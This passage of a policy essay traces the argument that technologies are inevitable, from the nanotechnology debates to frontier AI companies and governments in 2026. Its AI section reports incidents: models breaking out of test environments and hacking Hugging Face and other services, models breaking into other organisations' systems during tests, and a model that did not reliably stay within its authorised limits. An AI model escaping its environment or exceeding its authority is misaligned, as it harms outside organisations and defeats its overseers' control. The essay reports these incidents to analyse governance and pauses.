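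Bill Joy rejected defences because he thought these technologies were "too powerful to be shielded against" in the time available. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted governments to verify it with inspections like those for weapons treaties, and scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it.

Drexler, who favoured defences, and Joy, who favoured a ban, disagreed mainly about which of these difficult policies could work. Drexler thought that a ban could not work, and Joy thought that defences could not work in time. Each had a better case against the other's policy than for his own, and both policies could have failed.

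The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to inspire Joy's essay, replied that economic pressure made broad relinquishment unworkable. He argued that technology advances through thousands of small improvements, most of them harmless and profitable, and that a firm that stops making them loses its customers to one that continues. Kurzweil thought governments could halt this process only by abolishing economic competition, and that trying to halt it without doing so would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that could replicate in the wild, and cited programmers' response to computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up.

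Economic pressure explains well why firms keep making smaller electronics, but it gives no one a reason to build a machine that would consume the biosphere, because no one would buy it. Kurzweil's own exception fits this distinction. His comparison with computer viruses is less convincing, because people can restore an infected computer from a backup, but not the biosphere.

### Whether society can respond

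John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for extrapolating from the technology alone and ignoring the people and institutions around it. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, recalled that in 1974 some experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when it in fact had about 100.

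Their main example was genetically modified food. Protests, boycotts and regulators hindered its spread, which both supporters and opponents in the late 1990s had expected to be unstoppable. Public opposition and cleanup costs made StarLink, a modified maize, very unprofitable. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing it, but dealing with contaminated crops cost the company hundreds of millions.

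But farmers now grow genetically modified crops on about 200 million hectares worldwide. Brown and Duguid quote a supporter who had declared food biotechnology dead. Public resistance kept the crops out of most European fields but not those of North and South America. This is good evidence that a society can decide whether to use a technology at home, and weaker evidence that it can stop the technology altogether.

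Brown and Duguid also argued that replicators depend on their surroundings. A seaweed that escapes from an aquarium spreads only where conditions suit it and nothing eats it. Early artificial replicators would be much more fragile than seaweed, so people could control them by controlling what they need. Brown and Duguid were right that nobody knew how to get from computer simulations of nanomachines to working ones. They were equally doubtful that computers would soon learn to converse. That took about another twenty years, so their caution about extrapolation was a better guide to timing than to what would eventually be possible.

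### Bans, secrecy and inspections

Reynolds, a law professor, compared prohibition, military control and modest regulation. He thought a ban would be nearly impossible to define. A ban on assemblers alone would leave almost all the work that leads to one legal, while a ban on everything that might help would restrict chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Either would be hard to enforce, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that some laboratories built for themselves. Like Drexler and his co-authors, he thought a partial ban could be worse than none, because stopping even 99.999 per cent of the research might leave a few rogue states with a monopoly.

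This last argument holds only if a small secret programme could build an assembler. The microscopes were cheap, but none of the many well-equipped laboratories that have worked openly since 2003 has built one, so a few secret laboratories were probably less of a threat than Reynolds supposed.

Military control would have meant secret research and legal obstacles for everyone else. Under American nuclear law, some information is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Reynolds describes a small company with no government contracts that tried to patent an invention and learned that the invention included a secret concept used in making bomb material. The company could not lawfully keep looking at the invention until its staff had security clearances. Reynolds also expected secret machines to be less reliable, because fewer people would find their faults.

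Reynolds saw inevitability as a reason to reject prohibition, but not regulation. He preferred the approach scientists had taken to genetic engineering after the Asilomar conference, with open civilian research under fairly light rules. Laboratories would have to contain replicators and make them depend on substances that do not occur in nature, while export controls and licences for researchers would limit deliberate misuse.

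The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, took the danger more seriously and wanted much stronger controls. He agreed that governments would never give up technologies that could cure diseases and provide cleaner energy. They would also want to study dangerous machines to defend themselves. So he proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and call for sanctions, or even military force, against governments that broke the rules. Satellites might detect the heat of runaway replicators, and a tax on the firms that profit from these technologies could pay for research into safeguards.

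Hughes's own evidence makes his plan hard to believe in. He describes how the United States and Russia refused to accept nuclear inspections that could happen anywhere and at any time, and he says that nanotechnology would need even more intrusive monitoring because the facilities are smaller. He concedes that the plan may sound as unrealistic as a ban. Unlike a ban, it would let governments keep the benefits of the technology, so they would have less to lose by agreeing. But they would still have to open their military laboratories, and earlier negotiations had stalled over that.

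### What governments did

While these writers argued about replicators, governments mostly funded nanotechnology in a broader sense. The American government defined it as work with structures roughly between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, points out that this definition includes carbon nanotubes and powerful microscopes, neither of which lets anyone manufacture large objects under the control of a program. Chipmakers and chemists already worked at this scale, so nanotechnology in the broad sense already existed, but that was not evidence that assemblers were inevitable.

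President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 to coordinate and expand federal research. Officials had already used the apparent inevitability of nanotechnology to argue for early public spending. In 1999 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, wrote that "it no longer seems a question of whether nanotechnology will become a reality". It said the open questions included how important the technology would be and who would lead.

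Supporters of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act argued the same way. One of them, whom Mody quotes, warned in 2002 that Europe and East Asia were investing heavily, that a worldwide race was on and that America had to stay in the lead. President Bush signed the act in December 2003. It authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research over four years and called for work on the technology's effects on society. Congress replaced a proposed study of molecular manufacturing with one on "molecular self-assembly", a much less controversial subject because chemists already do it.

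From 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium. It worried that tiny particles already in products might be unsafe and that a few companies would control the technology. A moratorium makes sense only if governments can stop the work, so the group was rejecting the inevitability claim. Reynolds dismissed such calls as mostly a way to get attention and quoted one supporter who largely agreed. No government adopted a general moratorium, but the campaign helped move the public debate from imaginary replicators to real particles.

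In Britain, where Prince Charles had expressed concern about nanotechnology, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In July 2004 the two academies reported that they had found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They did not recommend a moratorium, but they advised regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, since a substance can behave differently at that size. They also advised against deliberately releasing nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more. They based their case on the evidence of harm, without claiming that anything was inevitable.

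The European Commission came closer to the inevitability claim. Its 2004 strategy for nanotechnology argued that a moratorium would deny people the benefits and might push research into countries without proper rules, but it accepted that Europe could regulate the products. Since 2013 the European Union (EU) has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredients and to notify the Commission of most of them before selling the product. Since 2020 it has required chemical companies to supply specific safety information about the nanoscale forms of their substances. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoscale particles, as a food colouring because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA.

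These rules apply to anything a company sells in Europe, so it cannot escape them by moving its factory. The fear that work will go abroad is therefore a better argument against restricting research than against regulating products.

### Inevitable, but in need of help

In *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow observed that promoters of nanotechnology often called its development inevitable when somebody proposed to restrict it, but called its future precarious when they wanted something from the government. They said it needed friendlier laws, public money because companies would not pay for risky basic research, and a sympathetic public because consumers might otherwise reject it, as many had rejected genetically modified food.

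Sparrow describes how people who oppose regulation typically retreat from one argument to another. They first say the technology is good. When someone questions this, they say nobody can stop a technology once it is possible. Finally, they say governments could regulate it, but no existing political movement is strong enough to make them. This last position is a claim about current politics, which can change much faster than the laws of economics.

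Promoters can answer that the technology is inevitable somewhere in the world, and that only their own country's share of the profits is in doubt. Sparrow allows that the two claims may be compatible, but he points out that worldwide development is the sum of what happens in each country. If every national programme depends on public money, and every government hears that its rivals will go ahead anyway, the technology may advance because they all believe it. To call it inevitable, promoters would have to show that enough of the work would continue without government support.

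Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, asks readers to imagine a television guest who announces that a small, unelected group is about to transform society and that nobody can stop it. Most viewers would be outraged, yet people react calmly to the same claims about nanotechnology. Sparrow accepts that rivalry makes restraint difficult, but argues that politics routinely deals with such problems, and that governments have dealt with some of them through weapons treaties. He concludes that a truly revolutionary technology should wait for a democratic decision.

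Mody, a historian of technology, found the same determinism among Drexler's critics. Mainstream researchers wanted to separate their field from Drexler's futurism, but many still wrote as though nanotechnology's arrival and its power to transform society were certain. They drew charts in which the smallest machine parts shrank and the largest artificial molecules grew until the two lines met. Such charts record what engineers have achieved but do not show that the trends must continue or that anything useful lies where the lines meet.

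Mody suggests that calling nanotechnology inevitable can help make it so. Advocates use such talk to attract researchers, money and institutions, and a technology with many supporters is harder to stop. This fits the American funding campaign well, though Mody interprets texts and does not measure how much the talk changed budgets. He also stretches his evidence in places. For example, he presents a passage by the chemist George Whitesides as expressing the belief that nanotechnology is inevitable, but Whitesides says there that cells already contain nanoscale machines and that engineers could learn from them, which doesn't imply that anyone is bound to build new ones.

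### The state of molecular manufacturing in 2026

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler, let alone a molecular factory or a dangerous replicator. The twenty years in Joy's forecast ended in 2020. He had also expected electronics made from single molecules to become enormously lucrative by 2010, but they did not.

Researchers have made progress on some of what an assembler would need. In 1989 IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with single xenon atoms. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It takes hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several every second. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing molecular machines. David Baker received a share of the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer, and Drexler had expected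 protein design to be the first step toward assemblers.

The broader field has produced stronger materials, better sensors and medicines carried in tiny particles. Success with sun cream and drug delivery does not confirm the predictions that alarmed Joy and motivated the Foresight Institute, because those were about assemblers. Someone who predicted in 2000 only that "nanotechnology" would arrive can still claim to have been right.

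### Technical obstacles

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could never work as Drexler described. He said their "fingers" would be too fat to pick out one atom among many and too sticky to let go of it. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together mechanically. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes as evidence that molecular machines can do precise chemistry.

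Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things cannot make crystals of silicon or most of the other materials that modern industry depends on. Assemblers that worked like cells would share these limits, while assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed, and biology would no longer be evidence that they were possible. Drexler had no experiment that could answer this objection.

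Smalley overstated the difficulty of handling single atoms. Earlier in 2003, researchers in Osaka had used the tip of a microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force alone. But they did this in a vacuum near absolute zero, conditions very different from those in a factory, and one successful swap gives little idea of how often a machine would make an error in billions of operations.

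In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, published the review that the 2003 act had ordered. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions molecular manufacturing systems could perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. It did not call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. This still seems the fairest judgement, since nobody has shown that assemblers would work or found a law of physics that rules them out.

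### No profitable steps

Drexler's case for inevitability depended on a series of steps that each pay for themselves, so even small doubts about each step add up. If a path has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working and making a profit, the chance of completing it is only about 35 per cent. With three independent paths of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 72 per cent. Drexler did describe more than one route, but 72 per cent is still well short of "almost inevitable".

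Each generation of smaller transistors in computer chips earned enough to pay for the next. Many early steps in molecular engineering were also profitable, but they did not lead toward building parts such as diamond gears. Companies that learn to design proteins use them to make drugs and enzymes, and the customers for those products do not need proteins that help build such parts.

The American company Zyvex was founded in 1997 to build an assembler. It had to earn money before it could do so, and customers would pay for other things, so it sold instruments and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes. One of its successors now makes a machine that can draw patterns on silicon with atomic precision. These were all sensible products, but none has yet led to an assembler.

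### Money for materials and chips

Drexler's supporters can reply that governments never seriously tried to build assemblers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has received more than $40 billion since 2001, and almost none of it went to that work. Officials and scientists who wanted a respectable field had reason to avoid associating with Drexler, and Smalley ended their 2003 exchange by accusing him of frightening children. Drexler thought assemblers were almost inevitable, but if fear of grey goo made funders avoid the subject, his warnings made them a little less likely.

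However, the technical doubts influenced the choice of what to fund. Reviewers tend to reject a project when nobody can say whether it will work, and without the project nobody finds out. The few attempts to find out were small. From 2008 a British research council paid for a five-year project to test proposals for building diamond with microscope tips. The physicists learned to switch the positions of individual silicon atoms, but they did not build diamond structures. This is only weak evidence that a better-funded project would have failed too, because the project was tiny compared with the Manhattan Project or the development of a new generation of chips.

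Technical difficulty probably explains most of the delay, because it made the early steps expensive and pushed profits decades into the future. Private investors stayed away because there were no intermediate products to sell, and governments chose not to fund the work in their place. Protein design suggests that money and profit also matter. It was extremely difficult too, but drug companies and medical funders wanted the results, and researchers kept working until they succeeded.

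Drexler gave specific reasons to expect steady progress towards assemblers, and those reasons have not held up, though he may still be right that assemblers will exist one day. No government prohibited molecular manufacturing, so a ban did not cause the delay, and Kurzweil's and Reynolds's claim that a prohibition could not work remains untested.

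## AI companies and governments under the belief in inevitability

Molecular manufacturing stalled partly because its early steps produced little that could be sold. But each generation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, has attracted enough customers and investors to fund the next. Several companies can build these models. Their leaders have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and they have explained in writing why they build it anyway.

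### Why companies build what they call dangerous

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

Altman made part of this argument again, for OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that is generally smarter than people. He warned that a superintelligent AGI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world", but he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Because he said "forever", someone could accept this claim and still think that governments could and should delay AGI by twenty years.

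Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, states the argument as a conditional. In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, the company says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its own work a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave that position to less careful ones.

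These are versions of the replacement argument, which justifies building only if the careful developer displaces a careless one or makes it more careful. So far, new developers have done little to displace existing ones. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly to keep Google from building AGI first, some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, and Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each group of founders was right that others would go ahead, but each also added a competitor, and all four companies now build frontier AI.

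Anthropic can argue that it influences its competitors. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. Those companies might have done so anyway, because the British government was asking companies for such policies at the time.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

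Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

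A company with a twelve-month lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind, so this rule would not require it to pause. If every company followed the rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is where the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that developers will take the least care. A promise to pause whenever competitors also pause would work better in a close race, but each company would need a way to verify that the others had paused, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

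The old promise also gave competitors some reason to expect that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards failed. In an assurance game, that expectation makes it easier for others to hold back. But a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives no assurance, and withdrawing it is at least honest.

### Essays that present AI as the next stage of history

Company leaders may also spread the belief in inevitability when they write for the public. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barkett finds that both leaders distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions, present AGI as the next step in human progress, mention the risks without letting them change the forecast, and describe a future that seems to need their companies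 without discussing those companies' commercial interests.

Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this presents years of disputed research and enormous investment as a plain fact that nobody chose. Altman and Amodei leave out slower paths to AGI, and paths under different institutions, rather than arguing against them, so readers may not notice that there was anything to decide.

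Barkett's argument is more convincing about Altman than about Amodei. For Amodei, Barkett relies on a passage saying that humanity was already heading somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but that passage is about democracy and the rule of law. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei allows that powerful AI could take much longer than he expects. Even Altman warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. He therefore called AI both certain and in need of investment. Robert Sparrow found that promoters of nanotechnology had done the same twenty years earlier.

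Barkett concludes that a company's position at the frontier pushes its leader towards this kind of writing, whatever his personality. Two essays are too few to show that, and Barkett accepts that they cannot show whether readers were persuaded. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used a larger sample, coding each sentence of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Claims of inevitable progress were part of the dominant story among enthusiasts, but the executives' views differed widely, and more so after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

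### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

Companies' actions when building becomes risky are better evidence than their leaders' writing, and 2026 provided several tests. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace deliberately.

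The signatories wanted the ability to pause, not an immediate pause, and the letter did not stop any work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had urged governments to build a similar ability, an "Off Switch". The signatories' reasoning fits the assurance game but not the stronger forms of the inevitability claim, since they believed that people could change the pace of AI if they had the right tools.

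The first pauses that summer had a different cause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research that let them execute code.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, and it restarted ten days later, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that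 the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company did not stop for longer because it felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This claim is weaker than inevitability because it requires only that another developer was close behind.

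Over the same period, Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Two competitors, alarmed by similar accidents, had thus slowed part of their work without any agreement.

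In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Any of them could still move ahead, and Musk's AI company released a new model on 12 August, according to *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (9to5Mac, 2026).

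### Amodei's essay and the September pause

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman promised to match the commitment and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

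The essay produced a commitment that outsiders could check, though it did not stop any training. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would admit embedded evaluators in at least some form, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI. The case suggests that a company can influence its competitors by going first, at least when the step is cheap, and admitting an evaluator costs far less than delaying a model.

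On 20 September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, tested its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose the restart until 23 October. The day before, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

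Competitors kept introducing new models during those 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By late November, OpenAI had released the 6.2 versions of Astra and a related model, Sol, and Google had released Gemini Neon, as Mowshowitz records in *AI #196*. The public therefore waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new Astra. OpenAI may have had commercial as well as ethical reasons for shelving the model,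 since customers don't want one that exceeds its authority.

### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and it was moving dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and similar work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the source of these details, also reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

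Amodei wanted Congress to make other companies follow. He proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, including a speed limit to stop AI from taking over AI research completely. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence could exceed that of people. OpenAI had already suggested tracking progress by measuring how well its models predict text.

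Yet Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe AI is possible. Only the first reason resembles the inevitability claim. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for the opposite order. The United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. In assurance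 game terms, Amodei expects the other side to build and plans accordingly, while Lifland wants to test that expectation before acting on it, even though the United States would lose some of its lead if the test failed.

### How soon others follow

How much one company's pause matters depends on how far behind the others are. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. Each of OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about a tenth as long as that gap, and Anthropic's six-week delay lasted about a third as long. If the leader had stopped completely while everyone else kept their speed, its lead would have shrunk by those amounts, but it shrank by less because some of the work continued.

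The short gap also limits what a careful company can achieve by keeping a dangerous ability to itself. After about four months, an open model may have a similar ability. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

But these calculations assume that followers would keep their speed if the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, comparing Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that they are about six or seven months behind American companies and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They save time by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by copying techniques that have already worked.

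Suppose that following American companies closely saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American computing power or methods to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because China is short of chips. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

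If this is right, the common argument that China will take over is too pessimistic about a modest slowdown. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, but they were considering a halt, which lets followers close the whole gap by copying what already exists. The slipstream effect slows followers less as they approach the leader, and not at all once they catch up. Both estimates can therefore be roughly correct.

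### Inevitability in the Senate

American senators heard the inevitability claim while first deciding how to regulate AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony into themes. She found that industry witnesses put forward, and senators repeated, the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it.

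William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because companies and researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at an earlier hearing. Dally was right about existing software. But training the next frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and chips can't be sent electronically like software.

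At another hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, rejected the idea of a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared AI to a gold rush with few rules and few people to enforce them. Two witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause of at least six months.

Leach goes too far in arguing that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to this view, and that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman had asked the senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing system. Congress did not adopt it, but Blumenthal would have had no reason to propose it if he thought the technology was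 beyond control. His remark about a pause was a political forecast, and he blamed the lack of rules, which Congress could have changed.

Leach appears to have coded the testimony alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same themes, and she did not count how often each one came up. She writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list places only eight of the 21 solely in that industry. Several others had worked in it or combined it with research. Her quotations show that both an executive and a senator described AI as unstoppable, but they are weaker evidence that this language decided what Congress did. She also observes that industry witnesses called AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back.

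### American policy

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its more than 90 measures include cutting regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and enforcing limits on chip exports more strictly. The plan argues that the leading country will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, but it doesn't claim that AI is unstoppable. A reader can infer that belief, since racing to be first makes most sense if somebody is going to win. But officials who only expected AI to be valuable would write much the same plan.

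Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls would be pointless if AI would arrive at the same time and under the same control whatever any government did. American officials therefore reject the inevitability claim when it concerns China's progress, even when they rely on something like it to resist limits at home.

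Profit has weakened the controls, as the market version of the argument would predict. The US government has licensed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips, such as the H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the government would keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

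On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that these controls work, and submit to outside audits. Trump called the agreement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

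The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that "America continues to lead the World". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) also reports that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. If he meant it, he doesn't need the inevitability claim to justify building AI, because he doesn't accept that AI is dangerous. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

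Other American politicians want to stop advanced AI development. In November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause it and to ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI researchers would need to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control.

### Talks between the United States and China

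In September Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

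Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and try to prevent misunderstandings, while continuing to compete. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement.

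By early December, the talks had produced a planned warning channel and an unwritten understanding, but no limit on development. They could still matter, because governments have raced against rivals they wrongly believed were racing, and a channel for explaining accidents could correct some of these mistakes. However, a government could safely rely on its rival's promise to slow down only if it could see what was happening inside the rival's data centres, and neither side has offered that access.

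### Europe and China

The European Union has made the most detailed attempt to control the form that AI takes. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them. The Act does not limit the size of a model, but it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

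The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to make European firms more competitive. This gives reason to expect that rivalry and lobbying influenced the decision. But officials did not claim that AI was unstoppable, and the same amendment banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent.

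China's government also wants both to win the competition in AI and to control the technology. In its 2017 development plan, it called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment and to keep their output within political limits. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's summary of the official news agency's report. Chinese officials may sincerely want this, but China is behind in AI and would also benefit if the leading country slowed down.

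### Stated and inferred belief in inevitability

The table separates decisions whose authors gave inevitability as a reason from those where an observer has to infer it.

| Decision or statement | Main reason given | Belief in inevitability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's essay on AGI, 2023 | Society can't and shouldn't stop AGI for ever | Stated |
| Dally's testimony, 2023 | The algorithms are already public | Stated |
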